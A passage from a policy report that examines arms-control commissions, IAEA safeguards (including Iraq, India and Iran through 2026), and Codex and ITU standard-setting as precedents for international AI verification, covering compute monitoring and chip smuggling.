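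By then the dispute had moved to more senior officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the August 1988 review of the treaty ended in disagreement over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and that the United States threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that during the review, a Soviet official told the Americans that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed destroying the radar. The official also informally suggested that the two countries run it jointly. A Soviet planning paper published by George Washington University recommended a fallback offer on the radar, but advised keeping the other American accusations off the summit agenda and leaving them to the commission.

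Foreign ministers settled the matter in September 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the radar would come down. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that it "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He also said the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders. If so, the Soviet delegates in Geneva may have been defending a story that their political superiors could not check.

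The commission had handled disputes well when one side could quietly stop doing something. At Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had to destroy an expensive building in full view of American satellites, which amounted to admitting a violation. A smaller dispute from the same years went better. In 1987, parts of dismantled ABM radars turned up near an electronics plant in Gomel, and the United States called this an illegal deployment. The Soviet Union allowed an inspection that the treaty did not require, and when the Americans were still dissatisfied, it destroyed the parts.

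### Did privacy bury violations?

In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission "an Orwellian memory hole into which our concerns have been dumped". Because complaints were made in secret, a government could accept a weak answer without voters finding out. The commission also had no power to punish anyone.

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, argued that privacy made settlements possible. Delegates, they said, could speak frankly and discuss an ambiguous activity before outsiders concluded that the other side was cheating and the agreements were collapsing. Both men had run the American delegation and had an interest in defending it. In 1979 they were also defending a process that the Carter administration wanted to extend to SALT II.

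Better evidence comes from the Reagan administration, which still reported in 1982 that, in every case the US had raised, the Soviet activity had stopped or further information had eased US concern. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) gives a similar account from the other side, in which most disputes fell into grey areas that the two governments resolved through agreed statements.

The commission then became much less useful because Washington began using it differently. A former arms control official says in the Los Angeles Times piece *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that Weinberger ordered Ellis to use the commission only to accuse the Soviet Union and forbade him to explore questionable practices with Soviet delegates. The official was plainly angry with the administration, and he exaggerates when he says that the commission stopped resolving issues, because the delegations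 still signed two understandings in 1985, including the one on radar testing.

Weinberger's charge looks weak for the 1970s, when Congress received the complaints and the activities mostly stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar is harder for the commission's defenders to explain. Private discussion made no progress for years, and the Bush administration later said that congressional votes condemning the radar had been of immeasurable value in persuading Moscow. Privacy seems to have helped while the facts or the rules were unclear, and public pressure once they were clear. Any private channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents would have to allow for both confidential discussion and public pressure.

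### Changing what the treaty meant

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty, under which its ban on developing and testing space-based defences did not cover new technologies such as lasers. This would have freed much of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, from the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union rejected this reading. The United States could have asked Soviet negotiators for an agreed statement supporting it, but would not have got one. Congress then barred funding for tests that the traditional reading prohibited, so the announcement had little effect on what the United States could test.

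The Clinton administration instead used the commission to address two questions about the treaty. The treaty prohibited giving other weapons the ability to stop strategic missiles, but it did not clearly distinguish those missiles from the shorter-range ones that both countries wanted to defend against. The break-up of the Soviet Union also left it unclear which of the new states were parties. After a review of the treaty in October 1993, the commission held many sessions on both questions, according to FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

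Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin themselves reached the understandings on faster defensive systems at their Helsinki summit in March 1997, and the commission's delegates turned them into treaty language. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, foreign ministers signed a memorandum on 26 September 1997 making Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty. The commission's representatives signed separate statements on slower and faster systems, an agreement on confidence-building measures, and new rules for a commission of five countries. These rules kept the proceedings private but generally allowed the parties to publish the agreements they adopted.

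After years of technical drafting, all five delegations could accept the texts, but the agreements also needed the approval of the US Senate, which probably would have refused it. Clinton never submitted them, and they never took effect. Many Republican senators wanted a national missile defence and saw no reason to confirm a treaty that stood in its way. Some argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and approving four successors would have undercut that argument.

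The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger and explained why. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the US withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days, work began on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty had prohibited, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The commission had no say in the decision to withdraw, and it ended with the treaty.

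### New START and the Bilateral Consultative Commission

Later arms control treaties set up similar commissions. Even the Reagan administration, despite its contempt for the original commission, created one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Its delegates also met in private, normally for two sessions a year, to discuss compliance and work out practical details of the treaty. They had much more information than Graybeal did, because New START provided for on-site inspections, regular exchanges of data and notifications about individual weapons.

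The commission last met in October 2021. Russia called off the next session, due to be held in Cairo at the end of November 2022, shortly before it began, during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States considered this a violation because the treaty contained no right to suspend, while Russia said that the general international law of treaties allowed it (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, 2025). The commission existed to discuss disagreements like this, but it could not meet without Russia. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and inspections.

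Both countries were still thought to be observing New START's numerical limits in late 2025. Russia offered to keep to them for at least a year after the treaty expired, without any monitoring. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", but the United States had not formally replied by December. The treaty expired in February 2026, which removed the commission's legal basis.

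As of December 2025, the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications, were still working. They can pass messages between governments, but they cannot replace delegations instructed to settle a dispute.

Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, proposes a new treaty built around data exchanges, notifications, inspections and meetings of an implementation body. He would raise or drop the limits on weapons so that the United States could respond to China's build-up. Russia's offer would instead have kept the limits and dropped the monitoring.

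## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the growth of its inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants to measure the material there and compare it with the operator's records. Neither the Geneva seismologists nor the US–Soviet commissioners had that right. In 1957 the agency could inspect only projects that it had helped or that a state had volunteered for inspection. Forty years later it could ask to see a workshop that made centrifuge parts and held no nuclear material. States usually accepted these wider powers after a scandal or a bargain made elsewhere, and each time they kept some limits on inspection.

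### Strong words and little to inspect

The idea of safeguards is older than the International Atomic Energy Agency. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada made sharing atomic knowledge conditional on safeguards acceptable to all sides (Fischer, 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*). President Eisenhower went much further in December 1953, when he said he wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to hand fissile material to an international agency until neither had enough left for a surprise knock-out blow. In *Looking back*, David Fischer identifies four main tasks in Eisenhower's plan and says that all four were unlikely to be carried out soon when the agency opened in 1957.

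The IAEA Statute therefore gave the agency the smaller job of promoting civilian nuclear energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its assistance did not further any military purpose. On paper, Article XII gave inspectors generous rights, including access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with safeguarded material. The agency only had to consult the state about which inspectors it sent. But these rights applied only to projects that the agency assisted or that governments asked it to watch, and the main suppliers preferred to sell reactors and fuel on their own terms.

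The Statute's voting rules have probably mattered more than its language on access. Of the 35 seats on the agency's Board of Governors, 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Under the IAEA Statute, the Board takes most decisions by simple majority and sets the budget by a two-thirds majority. No state has a veto on the Board, whereas a single objection could block the seismologists in Geneva. But the agency cannot punish violations itself and has to report them to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

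### Inspecting one facility at a time

The agency needed inspection rules once Japan asked it for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. The first safeguards document, which the Board adopted in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal power. India and the Soviet bloc had opposed safeguards, India because it thought inspections would apply to poorer countries but not to the nuclear powers. Soviet opposition faded around 1963. The Board then extended the rules to larger reactors and replaced them with a broader document in 1965. In 1966 it added plants that reprocess spent fuel, and in 1968 it added plants that make fuel.

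Inspectors could now follow material from a safeguarded reactor through the rest of the fuel cycle. However, each agreement covered only a particular plant, shipment or piece of equipment. A government could build a second reactor next door with its own technology and uranium, and the agency would have no right to enter it.

The agency took over most of its early inspections from the United States. Since 1955 the United States had been selling nuclear technology under bilateral agreements that let American officials inspect the buyer's plants. In 1963 it began transferring this work to the agency, starting with Japan. Buyers could accept an international inspector more easily than an official of the country that had sold them the reactor, and the United States could press other suppliers to use the same system. The transfers gave the agency plants to inspect and experienced inspectors several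 years before a treaty required its inspections.

The United States made an exception for Western Europe, where it had already agreed that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would inspect its own members. The Soviet Union regarded this as letting NATO allies check themselves.

### What the two powers wrote into the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The drafts left the safeguards article blank because the two governments could not agree about Euratom. The text they added in January 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and let them negotiate the agreements "either individually or together with other States". The Soviet Union got the IAEA named in the treaty, and the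 Europeans could deal with the agency as a group and keep Euratom's inspectors.

The two governments that drafted this expansion of the agency's mandate, its largest, exempted themselves from it. The treaty requires no safeguards in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their industries and expose commercial secrets while their American competitors escaped inspection. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspectors. All five nuclear powers eventually signed "voluntary offer" agreements, but International Information Programs, a US government information service, notes that these apply only to material and facilities that the state itself submits.

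After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, a committee open to all the agency's members spent almost a year writing a model agreement for states without nuclear weapons. The Board approved it in 1971. Each state had to set up a national accounting system and declare all its peaceful nuclear material, and inspectors could check the declaration. In return, states cut back the access that inspectors had been given under the Statute. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, for a limited number of days a year. A state could reject individual inspectors. It could also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine.

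The agency could therefore inspect far more plants, but its inspectors had less freedom inside each one. It could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere if it found a state's information inadequate, but for twenty years it almost never did.

### How inspectors count plutonium

Inspectors audit the nuclear material in an area of a plant. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what the operator has at the next stocktaking. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, even when the operator is honest, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

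The agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb after losses in manufacture, to decide how much missing material matters. The figures are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so the allowance for losses is fairly small.

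A late discovery is of little use, so the agency also sets detection times. It aims to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, within three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

Suppose a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakings. Its combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, or 2.4 kilograms. Inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, which is 3.9 kilograms, so that an honest plant triggers it only 5 per cent of the time. If someone takes 8 kilograms, the alarm goes off about 95 per cent of the time. The result is much worse with poorer measurements or a bigger plant:

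| Plutonium processed | Measurement error | Alarm level | Chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 kg | 0.3%, or 2.4 kg | 3.9 kg | 95% |
| 800 kg | 1%, or 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 0.3%, or 24 kg | 39.5 kg | 9% |

The amount in the last row is roughly a year's planned output at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. If inspectors there relied on an annual stocktaking, their chance of detecting a theft would be little higher than the false-alarm rate. They therefore take stock more often, so that less material passes through in each period, and they also use cameras and seals. A broken seal gives them a reason to ask who opened a tank, although it doesn't measure the plutonium inside.

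All of this works only on material that inspectors know about.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings and no evidence to support a special inspection.

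The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and let inspectors search without the usual limits. A defector described equipment that separated uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely abandoned. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

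The accounts for declared material had been accurate, as far as anyone could tell. The mistake was to treat them as evidence about the whole country. Iraq later admitted that, after invading Kuwait, it had also planned to make a bomb with highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, probably hoping to finish between inspections. The war ended that project before it produced a bomb, but even the declared material had been less secure than the records suggested.

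The agency first tried to use powers it already had. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The Board also adopted a rule called modified Code 3.1, which required states to supply design information for a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, the deadline was normally 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

North Korea soon tested the first of these. Samples taken there in 1992 suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council. This time the agency had found the discrepancy itself, but it still couldn't inspect the sites.

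### The Additional Protocol of 1997

Some of the changes that the agency wanted after Iraq needed new legal authority. A committee of the Board negotiated a model text, and the Board approved it in May 1997. This Additional Protocol gave inspectors much more to compare with a state's accounts:

- declarations about uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present
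- access to any building on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there
- environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment or reprocessing on a wall or a piece of equipment

Governments kept several protections under the Additional Protocol. They can limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial or security secrets, for example by covering equipment, and inspectors may not use the new access for routine sweeps of the country. Above all, each state decides whether to accept the protocol, so the countries where the agency would most like more access can legally refuse it. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not.

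Part of this history fits Ernst Haas's theory, because the agency's staff developed many of the new methods and pressed governments to accept them. But staff had known for years that the model agreement limited what they could see, and governments agreed to let them see more only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had embarrassed both governments and the agency.

### The US–India deal

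The United States initiated the next important change, which brought back the older kind of agreement. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, had restricted nuclear sales to any state other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless the agency inspected all of that state's nuclear material. India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons.

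In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade anyway. Under a March 2006 plan, India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still being built, under safeguards by 2014. It would keep the other eight outside safeguards, along with its fast breeder reactors and weapons plants, and would decide for itself which future reactors were civilian.

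The agency's Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008 without a vote. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, exempted India from its rule on 6 September. Several smaller members had objected, and the United States lobbied them hard. India's agreement follows the facility-by-facility model of the 1960s. India later accepted an additional protocol, but it mostly covers exports and gives inspectors none of the wider access in the standard text.

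Supporters argued, correctly, that some inspection was better than none, although several of the 14 reactors were foreign-supplied and would have been inspected anyway. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and nothing in the agreement prevents this. The agency gained more plants to inspect, but states now had less reason to open all of theirs. The agency's Board could have refused, since no member has a veto, but that would have meant opposing its most powerful member over a deal that offered the agency more work.

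### The 2015 agreement with Iran

An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed much of it. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in December 2003 but stopped in February 2006, the same month the Board reported it to the Security Council. The referral led to several rounds of UN sanctions, but it also caused inspectors to lose some of their access.

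Iran negotiated the 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the protocol again and to let the agency monitor centrifuge production, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. In exchange, the other parties would lift sanctions.

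Inspectors had never had such detailed access to a state that hadn't just lost a war. But the extra access and some of the funding depended on a political deal. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the agreement and applying the protocol at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions outside its regular budget.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although the agency had verified that Iran was complying. His administration objected to what the deal left out, including missiles and Iran's role in regional conflicts. As Wasil and colleagues note, Iran kept complying at first but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The agency lost access to the centrifuge workshops, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

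Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). ThePrint, citing an agency yardstick, reported that this is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The yardstick is presumably the significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, since the stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 times that amount.

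### Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Israel had almost certainly planned its campaign before the finding, but Iran has used the timing in its arguments ever since. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

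Some inspections resumed. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, agreed procedures with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on 9 September. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities.

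Without access, the agency used commercial satellite images. In early 2026, they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the uranium, and Iran replied that the site had been illegally attacked. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days after the second round.

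The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Statute required this step and the Board had postponed it for over a year. Russia and China joined Iran in warning against "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association expects no action from the council because Russia and China can veto it. In 2006, the council imposed sanctions after the Board's referral, so the agency's findings no longer have the same consequence, though the Statute has not changed.

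Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in June and September 2026, but by late November they had not returned to the damaged sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" towards their return in a report of 13 November. By then the agency had gone seventeen months without checking material whose diversion it aims to detect within one month. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

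Iran replied that inspections could not resume under an American military threat, according to Associated Press reporting in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. China and Russia supported this position in a joint statement carried by Hezbollah's television station, Al-Manar, in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*. Iran's foreign ministry said the country was staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the time being (Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA*, 2026).

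Iran also says that the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, repeats the accusation but offers no evidence that this has happened. Iran also has obvious reasons to keep inspectors away from its uranium. Still, an inspected state now has to consider that an accurate declaration could help a hostile government decide where to bomb. No safeguards agreement protects against that, and the agency cannot stop its own members from attacking the plants it inspects.

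### Plutonium, chips and AI models

Politicians and researchers who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want inspections like the agency's. These depend heavily on the physical properties of nuclear material. Few countries can produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and doing so takes large plants. Inspectors can weigh the material and measure its enrichment. They can also account for it as it moves, because material sent to a new site is no longer at the old one.

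AI models have none of these properties. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are a computer file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safety training. Much of this concerns models below the frontier, but today's frontier models may later become available to download.

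Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart of the agency is unlikely because verification is technically almost impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he points to the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, and how easily the technology can be built into other systems.

Supporters of the comparison mostly reply that inspectors should count computing hardware instead of models. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes cites. He wants a body that would do a similar job to the IAEA's without copying the agency, relying partly on security features in the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap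 and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that computation is measurable and that governments could control the supply chain at a few points. It calls for the means to halt dangerous training runs.

Monitoring chips and data centres deals well with the problem of copying, because physical hardware can't be downloaded. It deals less well with measurement. An inspector can use an instrument to tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, and counting them does not show which they did. Checking the computation itself would require methods that nuclear inspectors never needed.

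The amount that matters also changes much faster for AI than for nuclear material. The agency has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for decades because the physics of a bomb stays the same. A compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise it regularly. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could achieve that ability after three years with an eighth of the computation. An AI agency might have to lower its threshold repeatedly, each time bringing in developers who had previously been exempt.

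The IAEA does its most thorough work in states without nuclear weapons, while the strongest powers choose what to show it through voluntary offers. For frontier AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China. Voluntary offers are the closest nuclear precedent for inspecting them, but they would be a poor model for a body that had to find out what either country was not declaring.

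A chip register could also fail as safeguards did in Iraq, by accurately recording what was declared and missing the rest. Chips are already being smuggled. Gomes, drawing on US Justice Department records, describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

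## Two standards bodies: Codex Alimentarius and the International Telecommunication Union

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes standards for food, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes them for communication networks. Neither has inspectors, and governments and companies are free to ignore most of their standards. Governments have still fought over both bodies' texts. The fights at Codex became more serious after a trade treaty gave its standards weight in disputes over imports. ITU members split in 2012, when some tried to extend a telecommunications treaty to the internet. ITU now also writes standards for testing AI models.

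### How Codex adopts a standard

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up Codex in the early 1960s to protect consumers' health and keep the food trade fair. Many of its standards are numbers. A maximum residue limit, for example, is the largest amount of a drug or pesticide that may remain in a food. For veterinary drugs, independent scientists on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives first assess what people can safely eat. Governments then work through the eight-step process in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*:

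1. The commission decides to write a standard.
2. The secretariat arranges a first draft.
3. Governments and observer organisations comment.
4. A specialist committee revises the text.
5. The commission advances it as a draft standard.
6. Governments and observers comment again.
7. The committee revises it again.
8. The commission adopts it.

Adopting a Codex standard can take several years. The commission may send a draft back to an earlier step or hold it at Step 8, and it can skip Steps 6 and 7 by a two-thirds vote. Members look for consensus, but a simple majority of the votes cast is enough to adopt a standard, so a single government can't block one.

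### What the 1995 trade agreement changed

Before 1995, a government could decline to accept a Codex standard with little consequence. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened that January with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement. The agreement names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. If a country's import rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes they are legal. A country may set stricter rules, but it must be able to justify them scientifically if another government challenges them. A government that loses such a case and keeps its rules can face retaliatory tariffs.

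Trade negotiators had made Codex standards a reference point for trade law without amending Codex's own mandate. In Rome in July 1995, at their first session after the agreement took effect, Codex members welcomed the "new role" of their standards and agreed that Codex should keep its own objectives and procedures. In October a British minister told Parliament that Codex residue limits did not bind members (Hansard, 1995). She was right about Codex law, but a government that ignored a limit now also had to consider trade law.

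Delegates soon began to consider trade law when drafting. At the 1997 session, some of them wanted to rename a set of guidelines on food inspection to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO. The WTO's representative replied that the title would probably make no difference, and that governments with stricter rules might have to justify them. The commission adopted the guidelines by 46 votes to 16, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had itself pressed for a vote two years earlier, called this "highly inappropriate" because members had not had time to consider the legal effect on their own legislation, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report. Chile, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates supported the US position.

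### Growth hormones, 1995

That earlier vote concerned hormones that make cattle grow faster. The European Community had banned both their use and imports of meat from treated animals since 1988, and American ranchers wanted to sell there. In 1991, Codex members had refused to adopt residue limits for the hormones, so the subject was political before the WTO existed.

Draft limits for five hormones reached Step 8 again in July 1995. Delegates argued over whether to rely only on the available scientific evidence or also consider matters other than health. Spain, speaking for the European Union, proposed adjourning the debate until after a scientific conference planned for later that year. Fourteen of the EU's fifteen members voted, all for the delay. The United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, China and Japan were among those opposed, and the motion failed by three votes.

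The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and a majority agreed. The limits passed by 33 votes to 29. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, the European Community's observer complained that secrecy contradicted the commission's promises of greater transparency and cast doubt on the value of its standards. Secrecy may have protected small countries from pressure by either trading partner, but it also means that the published record doesn't show which countries voted for the limits.

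The same session adopted four principles on the role of science, over European opposition. The first required standards to rest on sound scientific evidence. Under the fourth, members that agreed about the health risk but differed on other grounds could decline a standard without preventing Codex from adopting it. The Europeans wanted to delete this principle. Declining a standard had carried few consequences for a government under the old system, but now it offered no protection against a complaint at the WTO.

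The complaint came in 1996. The next year, a WTO panel rejected the European ban in an interim report because the ban was not based on scientific evidence, according to FAO's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Cattle Rejected by WTO* (1997). On appeal in 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the Europeans had not produced an adequate risk assessment. But it overturned the panel's view that European rules had to match Codex standards, since that would have made voluntary standards compulsory. The EU kept its ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose retaliatory duties on European trade worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada to impose them on a smaller amount.

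The Codex limits strengthened the American case and weakened the European claim to be following international practice, but they did not decide the case by themselves. The dispute covered six hormones, and the Europeans also lost on the one for which Codex had no standard, because they needed a risk assessment whether or not a standard existed. The ruling did not open the European market to hormone-treated beef.

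### Ractopamine, 2012

Ractopamine is a feed additive that keeps pigs lean. When Codex failed to agree on limits for it in 2011, American officials complained in a joint statement, published by the US Trade Representative's office (USTR), that "political considerations" should not cloud the decisions of a food safety authority. American, Brazilian and Canadian exporters all stood to gain from a standard. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a standard would make bans such as those in China and Europe easier to challenge. China had voted against delaying the hormone limits in 1995, but now its own ban was among those likely to be challenged.

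The Codex commission adopted the ractopamine limits in Rome in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67. The expert committee had found that residues at the proposed levels had no effect on human health, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. European farm ministers deplored the adoption of a world standard by a margin of two votes and kept their ban, as Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported.

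| Session | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Adjourn the hormone debate | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt the hormone limits | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1997 | Adopt the inspection guidelines | 46 | 16 | 7 |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | 7 |

The trade agreement gave exporters a reason to force a vote and importers a reason to resist one, though it did not create these disagreements. Both sides might once have left a limit at Step 8, or adopted and ignored it, but now it could help win a case worth millions of dollars. More scientific work didn't settle the matter, because many opponents objected to the drugs for reasons other than the measured health risk.

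Limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, had reached Step 8 by 1995 (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1995). They were still at Step 8 twenty years and three expert assessments later, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). Zilpaterol, a growth promoter, went onto the expert committee's priority list in 2012, but members did not vote it through to Step 5 until 2022. The commission's chairman, Steve Wearne, then consulted nearly 90 members in search of a consensus (Leprêtre, 2024).

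These cases are a small part of Codex's work. The 2012 session also adopted more than 20 new standards, many with several provisions each, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Most technical decisions did not become political, and the disputes were over a few products that some countries sold and others refused to buy. Frontier AI models could easily become such a product, particularly if governments took up President Macron's idea of tying market access to AI safety principles, because delegates choosing a test would then also be choosing whose models could be sold.

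### The telecommunication union's treaties

The ITU began in 1865 as a telegraph union and now has 194 member states. Some of its work is binding, including the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides radio frequencies among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. Members also coordinate satellite orbits through the union. Governments have a strong reason to follow these rules because two countries transmitting on the same frequency can interfere with each other, and neither gains.

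A second treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, sets general principles for how networks in different countries connect and how their operators pay each other. The rules have expanded as the technology developed. According to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*, the first Telephone Regulations, in 1932, covered only a European system, and in 1988 members merged the telegraph and telephone rules into one text.

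ITU also issues technical standards for networks, which it calls recommendations. Companies should follow the relevant ones "to the greatest extent practicable", but the treaty states that recommendations do not have the same legal status as its own articles. A telephone company still has good reason to comply if it wants its equipment to work with everyone else's.

The internet developed outside this system. Engineers and companies wrote its protocols, and a private body, ICANN, came to manage its names and addresses. Many governments thought this arrangement gave the United States too much influence. In 2003 China proposed an international internet organisation and a treaty (Fidler 2013, *Internet Governance and International Law*). Governments settled on a discussion forum with no decision-making power. In 2006 ITU decided to hold a conference in 2012 to revise the 1988 treaty, and governments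 that wanted more control over the internet saw another chance to seek it.

### Dubai, 2012

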